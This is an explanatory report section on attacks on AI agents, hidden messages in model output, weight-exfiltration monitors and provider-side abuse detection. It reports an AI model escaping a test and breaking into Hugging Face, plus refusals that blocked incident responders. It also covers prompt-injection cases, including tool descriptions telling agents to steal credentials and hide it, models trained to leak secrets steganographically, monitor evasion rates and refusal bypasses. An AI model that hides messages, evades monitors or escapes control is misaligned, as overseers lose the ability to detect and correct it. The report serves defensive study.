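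The researchers chose prominent cases, and most of them were demonstrations. The increase therefore shows that researchers can now build longer attacks, but not that criminals carry them out more often. In one exception, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency in November 2024. That person wrote to the agent directly, so the case involved no planted content or covert channel.

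### Evidence of real attacks

The clearest real case of an agent's tools sending data to an attacker began in September 2025. It involved a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that provides outside tools to agents through a standard interface. A developer uploaded a copy of an MCP server for the email service Postmark to npm, a public library of software packages. A later version secretly sent the developer a copy of every email that passed through it.

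Koi, the security company that reported the case, estimated that about 300 organizations were using the package and that it was leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi assumed 1,500 downloads a week, a fifth of them in active use, and 10 to 50 emails a day from each organization. The Hacker News (2025) puts total downloads at 1,643. A fifth of that is about 330 copies, but the number of organizations could be lower because one organization can download a package several times. Koi called its figures guesswork, and neither source gives a confirmed number of victims.

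In the Postmark case, the agents used the tool as intended and the tool's own code copied the emails, so the attacker didn't have to deceive a model. The attacker still exploited the same trust as in the demonstrations, because users had given the tool permission to send email on their behalf.

A campaign in August 2026 tried to hijack the agents themselves. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a malicious MCP server that offered simple tools for formatting and summarizing text. The server behaved normally at first, then changed its tool descriptions, which agents read to decide how to use the tools. The new descriptions told agents to look for passwords and other credentials and to hide this from their users.

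The attacker tried to get the server into other people's software by proposing changes to projects on GitHub. One account submitted 23 proposals in about 75 minutes on August 10. When the security company Pillar reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were still open, and no project had merged any of them through GitHub's normal process. Pillar reported no victims, and there is no public evidence that the attempt stole anything.

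Attackers also plant instructions on ordinary websites. Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month for such instructions, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. SecurityWeek reports that the planted instructions included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to influence search results, and some malicious attacks. A small number were meant to make an agent send out data. *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) quotes Google's conclusion that attackers had not yet used researchers' more advanced exfiltration methods at scale.

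Google looked for known patterns and left out social media, so it may have missed newer attacks. It also counted instructions on pages, which do no harm unless an agent reads and follows them. The security company Forcepoint found malicious instructions on live websites in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Criminals seem increasingly interested in attacking agents this way. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing tools to do so. But none of these reports confirms a real attack in which someone kept control of a hijacked agent and sent it new instructions over time.

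### Defenses for agents

Willison calls the conditions for this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta": an agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside world. If any of these is missing, the attacker cannot use the agent to steal the data. But most agents are useful because they have all three, so removing one usually makes them less useful.

Brodt and colleagues rate defenses by how much each one interferes with an agent's work and how much effort it requires. The ratings are their own judgments, not measurements.

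| Defense | Interference with the agent's work | Effort to install | Effort to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent only the tools each step needs | Medium | High | Medium |
| Asking the user to confirm important actions | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Processing instructions and untrusted content separately | High | High | Medium |
| Resetting memory regularly | High | High | Low |
| Filtering content for malicious instructions | Low | Low | High |
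| Checking each action against the user's goal | Low | Medium | Low |

An agent can't leak files it can't open, so one defense is to give it fewer permissions. Rehberger runs OpenClaw on a separate machine with its own accounts and mailboxes, and says people can get a lot of value from an agent without giving it all their personal information. However, an agent set up this way can't help with anything in the user's main accounts.

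Default permissions for AI agents may be too broad. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (October 2026) covered a demonstration by the security company Zenity on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for business agents. AgentCore's default permissions gave each agent broad access to the others in the same customer account and region. By hijacking one publicly accessible agent, the researchers could therefore reach all the others, read private conversations and alter the agents' long-term memory.

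A vendor can also remove a risky function. Researchers got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer through its web-fetching tool. Willison reports that by July 2026 Anthropic had stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. That closed the leak but made the tool less useful for research that moves from one page to the next.

**Confirmation before sending.** Asking the user to confirm can stop a leak even after an attacker has deceived the model. The security company Manifold found that other browser extensions could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read a user's email, documents and calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, but critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because the theft would then be silent.

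Confirmation works only if people read the requests, and Claude Code's users approved nearly all of them. Asking less often creates a different problem, because someone has to decide which actions are harmless. Microsoft let Copilot Cowork send email to the user's own inbox without approval, but Willison describes how an attacker could leak data when the user viewed such a message, because displaying its images contacted an outside server.

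**Separating untrusted content from private data.** An agent could plan its work from the user's request alone, before reading any email or web page. Instructions in an emailed invoice, for example, could not then make it use a tool outside the plan. They might still change the details of a permitted step, such as the text of an email it sends. The agent would also be less able to adapt to unexpected findings.

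A stricter design uses one model for the user's instructions and another for untrusted content. Brodt and colleagues classify this as prevention and expect most other defenses only to reduce the risk. But it requires redesigning the agent and makes it harder for the agent to use information from earlier in a conversation. ChatGPT had a simpler form of separation, which normally prevented it from using memory and connected services in the same chat, but ZombieAgent got around it.

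Planted instructions can last until someone finds and removes them. An agent could ask the user before saving a memory, as Rehberger proposed to OpenAI in 2024. For personal agents, he recommends software that detects unexpected changes to settings and instruction files. Regular resets remove planted instructions but also delete useful memories.

Tool descriptions need similar checks, because Deadbugz changed its descriptions after users had connected to the server. Fogel recommends that an agent's software save a digital fingerprint of each tool's description when the user approves the tool. If the description changes, the software should require new approval before the tool can influence anything sensitive.

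Rehberger also advises companies to keep a list of the agents they run and to log prompts, since otherwise it is very hard to find out why an agent did something. They should be able to switch an agent off at once and replace its passwords and keys. However, prompt logs may contain the private data that the company is trying to protect.

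## Experiments on hidden messages in model output

Logging an agent's prompts and answers helps an investigator only if the text shows that something is wrong. Steganography hides a message inside innocent-looking content so that observers don't notice it, whereas encryption hides only what the message says. Language models can produce large amounts of fluent text, and researchers have tested whether that text could carry hidden messages and how defenders could find or destroy them. The experiments described here are all researchers' demonstrations.

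### How a choice of words can hold a message

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "Thank you for your", for example, "email" and "message" might be equally likely. If the software chose between them based on a secret message instead of at random, the choice would carry one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Readers would notice nothing odd, because either word fits.

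The standard definition of perfect security for hidden messages comes from the computer scientist Christian Cachin, who published it in 1998. As *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) explains, a system is perfectly secure if texts with a hidden message have the same probability distribution as texts without one:

P(text, with a message) = P(text, without a message), for every possible text.

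An observer then has no statistical difference to find, however many texts or computers they have.

The same condition limits how much a sender can hide. Suppose ordinary text continues with "email" 90% of the time and "message" 10% of the time. A sender who used each word half the time could hide one bit per choice, but an observer with enough samples would notice that "message" appeared too often. To remain undetectable, the sender has to keep the 90–10 split, which reduces the average to about 0.47 bits per choice. This figure is the entropy of the choice, a measure of its unpredictability given by H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that a perfectly secure system can hide no more information than the entropy of the ordinary text. After a phrase such as "the United States of", the next word is almost certain, so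 it can carry almost no hidden information.

Perfect security also requires the sender and receiver to have the same language model, secret keys, random-number generator and context for each text, according to *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024). A receiver who sees a published report but not the prompt behind it would lack the full context. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) distinguishes such systems from linguistic steganography in general, which may not require shared private keys.

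Defenders can't count on a scanner that sees only the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) restates a 2002 theorem by Hopper and colleagues. If ordinary cryptography works, then for any practical detector there is a way to hide messages so that the detector flags them hardly more often than it flags innocent text. The theorem's method may be too slow to use, but the result helps explain why much of the defensive research examines the model or the server that runs it.

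### A model trained to leak secrets

Some organizations run downloaded models on their own computers to keep their data private. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on this setup. The attacker trains a model to take secrets from its prompts and hide them in its answers, then offers the model online as a tool for some ordinary task.

Suppose an accounts department uses such a model to draft replies to suppliers, and one prompt contains a password. The reply looks like a normal email, but an attacker posing as a supplier needs only the decoding rule to recover the password from it. The model makes no network connection of its own, so an allowlist can't block the leak.

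The researchers trained versions of two small open models, Llama and Ministral, to hide 32-bit secrets, each equivalent to four letters. Llama conveyed an unfamiliar secret without error 87% of the time when the rest of the prompt came from its training data, and 56% when the prompt was new. With Ministral, comparing three answers that hid the same secret raised the success rate from 78% to 97%.

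These results depended on favorable conditions. The prompts clearly labeled the secret. When the researchers buried it in a long passage, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71% (random guessing would get 50%). Accuracy also dropped for secrets longer than 32 bits.

The method hid about one bit per token. At that rate, a short password would fit in a paragraph, but a one-megabyte payroll file would need about eight million tokens, even if the model made no mistakes.

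The paper's own test gives little support to the claim in its abstract that the models can evade human detection. Three people judged each text, knowing that some came from a tampered model. Their majority verdict was right about 80% of the time for single texts and 86–91% of the time when they compared a tampered text with a clean one. Odd spellings and capital letters often made the tampered texts recognizable. Readers with no reason to be suspicious would probably notice far fewer of them.

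The hidden behavior was also easy to remove. After further training on about 1,500 ordinary examples, the models no longer conveyed any secret in full, and after 7,000 their hidden bits were no more accurate than guesses. A company that trains a downloaded model further for its own work might therefore remove such a leak without knowing it was there.

### Looking inside the model

A company that doesn't retrain its model could instead look for the leak by comparing the model's writing with normal text, as the definition of perfect security suggests. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, found that this doesn't work well for trained models. Any further training changes how a model writes, and a hidden message can cause changes no larger than those from harmless training.

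The researchers examined the model's internal activity using probes, simple programs trained to extract one piece of information from the numbers a model computes as it writes. They gave models known secrets and checked how well probes could recover them. If the defender knew the hiding method, probes on the last layer usually recovered 95–100% of the hidden bits from a tampered model, compared with about 60% from an unmodified one. A second kind of probe worked without knowledge of the method, but the difference between tampered and unmodified models was smaller, and one heavily retrained model was harder to distinguish.

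Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) showed with five models in *Now You (Still) See Me* that further training can defeat such probes. They restored detection on all five by using test prompts that fixed the sentence structure and varied only the topic. The tampered models had relied on freedom in their wording to disguise the secret inside their internal activity, and these prompts left them much less of it.

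These tests are useful to a company that runs an open model or a platform that distributes one. A customer who reaches a model through an API cannot see its internal activity and would have to rely on the provider. The probes look only for the kind of secret the tester planted, so a clean result does not rule out a leak of something else.

### Rewriting the text

A defender can also destroy a hidden message without finding it. If the message depends on exact word choices, a second, trusted model can paraphrase the text before it leaves the organization. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) notes that slight changes to the text completely destroy the messages in many earlier systems.

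Meier and colleagues recommend paraphrasing as a defense against their own attack, but they base this on how the attack works and did not measure the effect of paraphrasing. They did try reading the secret from only the later parts of an answer, and still recovered 80–98% of the bits. A defender would therefore have to rewrite the whole text.

Newer designs are harder to disrupt. Perry and colleagues built systems intended to survive paraphrasing. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) describes a message carried by the content of a model's reasoning. It reports that ordinary paraphrasing left the message intact, while rewriting aimed at the specific content that carried it cut accuracy by 58–72 percentage points. To use that defense, the defender must know or guess where the message is.

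Paraphrasing has drawbacks even when it works. A company could rewrite a newsletter automatically, but a lawyer would not want a model to reword a contract, and a small change could break program code. The second model must also come from a source the company trusts.

### Models that hide messages on request

Most experiments so far have required training a model to hide messages. *StegoMemory* (2026) tested whether existing models would hide a message when asked. Across ten older models, including GPT-4o and o3, the average share of correct results ranged from 48% to 76%. Refusals ranged from 5% to 39%, and the remaining attempts produced faulty messages. The more capable models refused more often but made fewer mistakes when they tried.

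In this case the sender only has to control what the model reads, and the receiver has to know the agreed rule. An attacker who had already hijacked an agent might therefore try to disguise its reports. Roughly half the attempts failed on most of these models, so the attacker would need some way to check what arrived. Newer models may do better, or they may refuse more often.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies, several from 2025, in which models could reason in simple codes when instructed to but did worse as the task became more complex. The paper also points out that looking for strange reasoning is an unreliable way to detect hidden messages, because they can look normal and strange wording can be a harmless product of training.

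Their alternative is to measure what a text enables its readers to do. The auditor gives the same text to two models of similar ability, one that may know the code and one that doesn't, and measures how much it improves each model's performance on a task. The difference is the "steganographic gap":

gap = improvement for the informed reader − improvement for the uninformed reader.

Suppose both models pass 40% of a set of tests without the text. With the text, the informed model passes 80% and the uninformed one 50%. They improve by 40 and 10 points, and the 30-point gap suggests that the text contains help only the informed model can use. In controlled experiments, the gap changed with the strength of the hidden code and the ability of the uninformed model.

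This method can work even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary output, because it examines the message's effect on the receiver. But the auditor must be able to test the receiver. That may be possible when an AI model writes for another model or for itself, but not when the receiver is a criminal reading a company's emails.

### Checking whether a server's answers are genuine

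An attacker who breaks into an AI company's servers may want the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Those servers have to send answers to customers, even if the company blocks every other connection. Rinberg and colleagues studied whether an attacker could smuggle the weights out in those answers and how the company could limit this.

In their model of the attack, the intruder controls the server and can alter every answer, while an accomplice outside sends requests and collects the replies. The accomplice must know the decoding method and, in the worst case, also knows the seed, a number that determines the software's "random" choices. The defense works as follows:

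1. A separate system records each request, its answer and the seed.
2. A trusted server picks some of these records at random and runs the same model on them with the same seed.
3. It compares each token in the recorded answer with the one that the seed should have produced.
4. Security staff investigate suspicious differences.

The seed removes most of the unpredictability that a hidden message needs. If it fixed every token, an attacker could not change any word without creating a mismatch. But when two tokens are almost tied, tiny rounding differences between computers can change which one is chosen. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens were uncertain in this way. If an attacker could choose between two options at each of these tokens, the hidden message would be limited to roughly 0.02 bits per token, or ten bits in a 500-token answer. This is a simplified estimate that assumes, among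 other things, that the receiver does not know the seed.

They also calculated the most information that an attacker could hide in the tokens that their checker would accept. If it accepts n different tokens at some point in an answer, an attacker can hide at most log₂ n bits there. For Qwen3-30B, an open model, the checker reduced the information that an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5%, a slowdown of more than 200 times. Stealing one terabyte of weights from a model that produces one terabyte of answers a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

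These figures are upper limits on how much an attacker could hide and do not measure how often the system would catch an attacker. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 10⁻² in its abstract and 10⁻²% elsewhere, a hundredfold difference. Checking an answer takes fewer computing resources than generating it, because the trusted server can process all the tokens at once, but it requires secure records and a second server that the intruder cannot reach.

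Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine small signs of tampering across many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, addressed that problem. Their monitor first uses harmless traffic to estimate how often answers contain different kinds of mismatch, then keeps a running score for each kind. Each score starts at 1, and after every answer the monitor multiplies it by

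1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer contains that kind of mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain it, and λ sets how much the answer affects the score. On harmless traffic the multiplier averages at most 1, so the score does not tend to rise. If mismatches become more common than q, the score tends to grow. The monitor averages seven such scores and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, as long as the prompts and software still resemble those used for the estimates.

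The researchers tested four models on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. A weaker attacker, who did not know the seed, triggered an alarm in every stream. A stronger attacker knew the seed and altered only tokens that were nearly tied. The results below for the stronger attacker come from the fastest leak tested on each model.

| Model | Answers before the weaker attacker triggered an alarm (median) | Stronger attacker's hidden bits per token | Stronger attacker's streams that triggered an alarm |
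|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

No harmless stream triggered an alarm. The researchers also turned the 2025 checking rule into an immediate alarm, a use its designers had not proposed. That alarm went off on nearly all the harmless streams and missed the weaker attacker entirely.

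The two models on which the stronger attacker mostly evaded the monitor also produced more mismatches in normal use, which made the attack harder to detect. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a terabyte of weights would still take more than 500 billion answers of 500 tokens each, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 17. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their monitor cannot prevent the theft of such small secrets.

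This kind of check would also miss a model like the one Meier and colleagues trained. It confirms that an answer came from the expected model, and a model trained to leak would produce the same leaking answer on the trusted server.

### Whether attackers have a use for it

The attackers behind SesameOp only encrypted their messages. Nobody was reading the text stored in their OpenAI account, so they had no need to make it look innocent. Encrypted messages can also carry far more data than secrets hidden in ordinary text. Hiding a 30-megabyte upload to Claude's Files API in 32-bit secrets would take 7.5 million texts.

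Steganography is useful when someone inspects the content and would stop anything that looked encrypted or out of place. For example, an AI provider might scan stored messages, or a company might review everything its agent sends. Steganography could also help an attacker whose target publishes a model's writing but blocks internet access on the computer running the model.

A limited search of web and news coverage found no real attack that hid messages in text written by a language model. Good steganography is hard to notice, so some cases could have gone unreported. But malware that receives such messages has to contain the means of decoding them, which analysts can find in a copy of the program.

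The closest real case was discovered through the malware itself. In February 2026, *StegaBin* (Burckhardt and van der Zee, 2026) described 26 malicious packages on npm, the public software library, and linked them to a North Korean campaign. The packages looked like tools for programmers. According to The Hacker News, the packages found their C2 servers by reading addresses hidden in three harmless-looking computer science essays on the text-sharing site Pastebin. The attackers combined dead drop resolving with steganography by hiding the addresses in small changes to the essays, which does not require a language model.

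Attackers do distribute tampered models, as TrojanStego assumes. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of about 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious models. They had 2,428 downloads in total, though a download does not prove an infection. The files in the main campaign contained an ordinary Windows program for controlling a computer remotely.

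Remote control makes sense for most attackers because it gives access to whatever the victim's computer can reach, while a model like TrojanStego leaks a few letters at a time and only from its own prompts. But on a computer with no outside connection, the text that employees copy out and publish may be the only channel.

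## What AI providers can see and stop

When an implant sends its messages through an AI service, the provider can see much more than the victim's network defenders can. It knows which account or key made each request, and it can read any content that the attacker has not encrypted separately. In ShadowLeak, the theft of email details through ChatGPT's Deep Research, only OpenAI could have stopped the data on its way out.

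### What a provider can observe

Providers need many of these records anyway, to bill customers and keep the service running.

| Record | What it could reveal | When it reveals little |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Several accounts that belong to one attacker | The user is anonymous or gave a false identity |
| API key and source address | One key in use at unrelated companies | The implant uses the victim's own key |
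| Stored messages and files | An account that stores text but never queries a model, as in SesameOp | The attacker encrypts the content, which leaves only the pattern of use |
| Prompts and answers | CLOSEDQUORUM's menu of actions, or VOLTA's profile of a victim | The provider does not keep them |
| Pages an assistant opens | An obscure site that many separate visitors ask for | The orders are on a popular site such as GitHub |
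| Tool calls | An agent that sends out files nobody asked it to send | The customer's own software runs the tool |

Account details are useful because outsiders may recognize them. OpenAI (2025) banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators were probably working for Chinese intelligence, and someone had reportedly also used the email address behind one account to send phishing messages.

A provider can log the activity of tools that run on its own servers, such as Deep Research's browser. When a customer's software runs the tool, the provider sees only the model's request and whatever result the software returns to the model. In the Postmark case, the provider would have seen the agent's request to send an ordinary email, but not the secret copy.

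### What providers cannot see

OpenAI could not read the SesameOp malware's encrypted messages, but it could still see the API key, the timing and the number of requests. OpenAI usually keeps abuse-detection logs for no more than 30 days, so a tip may arrive after they have been deleted.

Some business customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after processing them. The provider can still run automatic checks as a request passes through, and it has billing records, but an investigator cannot read old conversations. An attacker who steals such a customer's key gets the same protection, but cannot use the account to store messages because the provider does not keep them.

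When access is anonymous, as in Check Point's test of Copilot and Grok, the provider has no account record. If an attacker uses a stolen key, the record shows the key's owner instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists this disguise as one of three things attackers gain from a stolen key, along with its resale value and free computing. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organizations and their software suppliers for a month, using only keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests would blend in with the owners' own.

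Reselling access to a model hides the user from the model's provider. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had sent Claude almost 300,000 of its customers' requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. If one of them had been an implant, Anthropic could have read its prompts but would not have known whose machine they came from. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) warns that services that pool many keys behind one address can hide individual usage patterns from safety monitoring. It adds that providers can look for the network infrastructure these services use.

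Legitimate resale also splits the evidence between companies. When a business uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, its account is with Microsoft, so Microsoft holds the customer records.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a growing number of cases in which attackers appeared to use several providers' models. CLOSEDQUORUM is built to use four providers, each of which would see one question and one vote but not which action won.

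### What the providers' threat reports document

Most published cases concern people who used a model to help with an attack. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was offensive tooling, and 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

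C2 comes up in these reports mainly as something attackers wanted help building. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes Russian-speaking users who asked ChatGPT for help with Windows malware and with setting up C2 servers. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) covers Korean-language accounts that tried to develop malware and C2 tools. Their activity overlapped with a campaign described by the security company Trellix, in which attackers used GitHub for C2. If the same people were behind both, they ran C2 through GitHub, a trusted service, and used ChatGPT only as a programming assistant.

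The espionage group behind GRIDTIDE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks as UNC2814, similarly used Google Sheets rather than Gemini as a relay. It sought Gemini's help in finding flaws in routers and other devices.

Anthropic's September 2026 report lists six ways in which suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, moved stolen data: consumer cloud storage, a private storage device, Telegram bots, storage inside victims' own cloud accounts, command-and-control channels and bulk downloads through APIs. The list does not include an AI service, although the attackers used Claude heavily in their intrusions. None of the report's cyber cases involved Claude as a relay.

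OpenAI's 2026 reports mostly cover other kinds of abuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, covers scams, online targeting and influence operations, and the June, August and October reports also cover influence operations.

SesameOp is the clearest published case of a real covert channel through an AI provider. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published anything showing that OpenAI had flagged the account before Microsoft reported it.

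| Case | Use of the AI service | How it came to light | Known duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Message store | Microsoft's responders found the implant | Not published |
| PromptSpy | Source of decisions | The security company ESET identified the malware | Not published |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Running intrusions, partly with stolen keys | Not published | About three weeks for one key |
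| Attacks on European political parties | Running intrusions with stolen keys | Not published | One month |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Writing scripts and posts | A tip from outside investigators | Not published |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | Building and running fake accounts | Anthropic's own detection | Not published |

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Anthropic says which of these led to the discovery of several influence operations, but it does not say this for the cyber cases, so an outsider cannot tell whether its monitoring caught the stolen keys or a victim complained.

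The attackers used one key for three weeks, which may differ from how long Anthropic took to notice. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* gives a clearer starting point for an attempt to copy the reasoning of OpenAI's models. The earliest activity that OpenAI observed was in the first week of July 2026, and it announced the disruption on September 30.

The lack of covert-channel cases may mean that attackers seldom use AI services this way, or that providers fail to notice when they do. The reports don't contain enough evidence to tell which. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable ones it found, not as typical misuse.

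In one respect, a covert channel should be easier for a provider to study than an influence operation. Anthropic can watch people prepare propaganda but can't see what happens to it once they publish. An implant that depends on an AI service has to keep contacting that service, and each message gives the provider another chance to notice it.

### Closing accounts and revoking keys

Revocation, which OpenAI used against SesameOp, works best when the AI service is the attacker's only link to the implant.

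PromptSpy's operators control infected phones through their own server, separate from the AI service. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that they can use this connection to replace the malware's Gemini keys, so if Google revokes a key, the malware loses access to the model only until the operators send another. Google has disabled the assets associated with the activity, but it concluded that the developers had planned for such measures. The separate server also puts the attacker at risk, because defenders have a suspicious server to find and block.

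Closing an attacker's account usually comes too late to stop file theft through a hijacked agent. It prevents further uploads, but the attacker may already have downloaded the first files. Anthropic's proxy for Cowork avoids this problem by rejecting the upload at the start.

Well-funded attackers keep spare accounts in case others are banned. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them and act against them all at once.

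That approach may not work well against covert channels. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. The account SesameOp used made only "limited API calls", so there was far less activity to detect.

### Identity checks and leaked keys

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from countries it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Checks like these make it harder to open accounts for storing messages or receiving stolen files, but they do not prevent misuse of a genuine customer's key.

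Criminals have experience defeating identity checks. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report set up verified accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces, partly by automating the verification steps. It also sent people to fake verification sites that passed their details to the real service, so the victims completed a genuine check and the group took over the result. Anthropic does not report that the group used these methods to get Claude accounts, but an AI provider's checks would have the same weakness.

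A provider can deal with stolen keys by searching public code, apps and malware samples for its own keys and revoking them as soon as it finds them. Attackers search the same places. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys, so attackers may soon use a key that a developer publishes by mistake.

Scanning cannot find keys that never become public. The group that attacked identity checks also planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. This exposed the vendor's keys for several AI providers, and the attackers switched to using those keys for their own work. They then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. In another scheme, malware on a victim's computer kept collecting new login sessions after the victim had reset the old ones.

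Providers can also let a key work only from the customer's own network addresses. This would have hindered the activist who used stolen keys from other addresses, but not NIK C2, which sends its requests from the victim's machine.

### Limits on fetching, storage and prompts

Limits on web fetching, such as OpenAI's check on links, counter relays like the one Check Point built and reduce leaks from hijacked agents. These limits work even if the provider hasn't identified the attacker.

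Storage limits are a weaker defense against C2. A size limit or an expiry period of several days would not have interfered much with SesameOp's short-lived commands. A size limit would do more against exfiltration, where the attacker may want to move whole folders. For C2, the provider would do better to look at how an account behaves, which it can do without reading messages.

A restricted mode protects likely targets, such as journalists or executives, by turning off features that an attacker could use. Without web fetching, memory or connected mailboxes, a hijacked assistant has little to steal and few ways to send it. The mode doesn't stop an implant, because the attacker chooses the account and would leave the mode off.

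Refusals and prompt filters matter most for malware that relies on a model for decisions. Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* that attackers whose logs Cisco Talos studied often got past these safeguards simply by claiming to have permission. When a model refused, one attacker switched to an uncensored model and finished the task. Stronger safeguards can still push attackers away from a particular model. Anthropic says that Zhipu, a Chinese company, stopped trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

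### Sharing what each provider knows

When an attack uses several companies' models, no single provider sees all of it, so each has reason to tell the others what it finds. Anthropic publishes attackers' domains and network addresses and passes further details to other companies and authorities. Network owners can search their records for these domains and addresses, and other providers can look for accounts linked to them.

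Providers also need information from outsiders. Microsoft told OpenAI about SesameOp, and information from two groups of outside investigators led Anthropic to the Central African operation.

Shared indicators go out of date, however. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products recognized its malware, and to modify and rebuild any program those products caught. Descriptions of an attacker's behavior tend to stay useful longer than lists of addresses.

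### What monitoring costs customers

Customers give AI services contracts, medical questions and payroll data. A provider that searches this material for attackers also examines other customers' data. Anthropic's account of the Moonshot case includes a user who had uploaded surveillance footage of one person, and an engineer whose work exposed passwords from several Chinese companies. These users had never chosen to deal with Anthropic, and it could describe their requests only because it had examined them.

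Even an accurate detector would accuse many innocent customers. Suppose that a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of them are covert channels, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 real channels and about 10,000 innocent accounts:

share of alarms that are correct = 90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

If the provider automatically closed every flagged account, it would cut off roughly 110 legitimate customers for each attacker. Its staff could review the accounts first, but they would have to check thousands of them and probably look at customers' messages. These numbers are illustrative, but the problem arises whenever abuse is rare. A provider can wrongly flag fewer customers by waiting for several signs to coincide, but it may then react later.

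### When safeguards block defenders

People who investigate an attack need to work with the same commands and malicious files as the attackers. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an incident responder from an attacker.

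Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* identifies the intruder as an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test in which its safeguards were deliberately turned off.

Talos says the change of model delayed the response. Hugging Face does not mention a delay, and reports that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. The refusals were still an obstacle, and a company without its own computing power or experience with open models could have been stuck. Fortune (2026) reports a related complaint that providers may flag a defender's account during an incident.

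Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready on one's own systems, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Talos is more critical of the safeguards, calling them "a bug" when they get in the way of security teams, and wants organizations to decide for themselves what their models may do. It suggests hosting a model privately, sharing one with other companies in the same industry, renting capacity from a company that adds no refusals of its own, or automatically sending refused requests to a second model. Talos also advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse, but does not publish a refusal rate for any product.

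Providers could instead give verified defenders looser limits. But attackers want that access too, and Anthropic reports that some groups already try to reach restricted models through trusted-access programs, AI vendors and evaluators. Even so, looser limits would be easier to supervise for a small group than for everyone.

### What outsiders would need to judge detection

Neither Anthropic's September report nor Google's May report gives a detection rate, the share of abusive accounts that the company finds. The rate can't be calculated from the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study, because they include only banned accounts with enough detail to analyze, and nobody knows how many abusive accounts went undetected.

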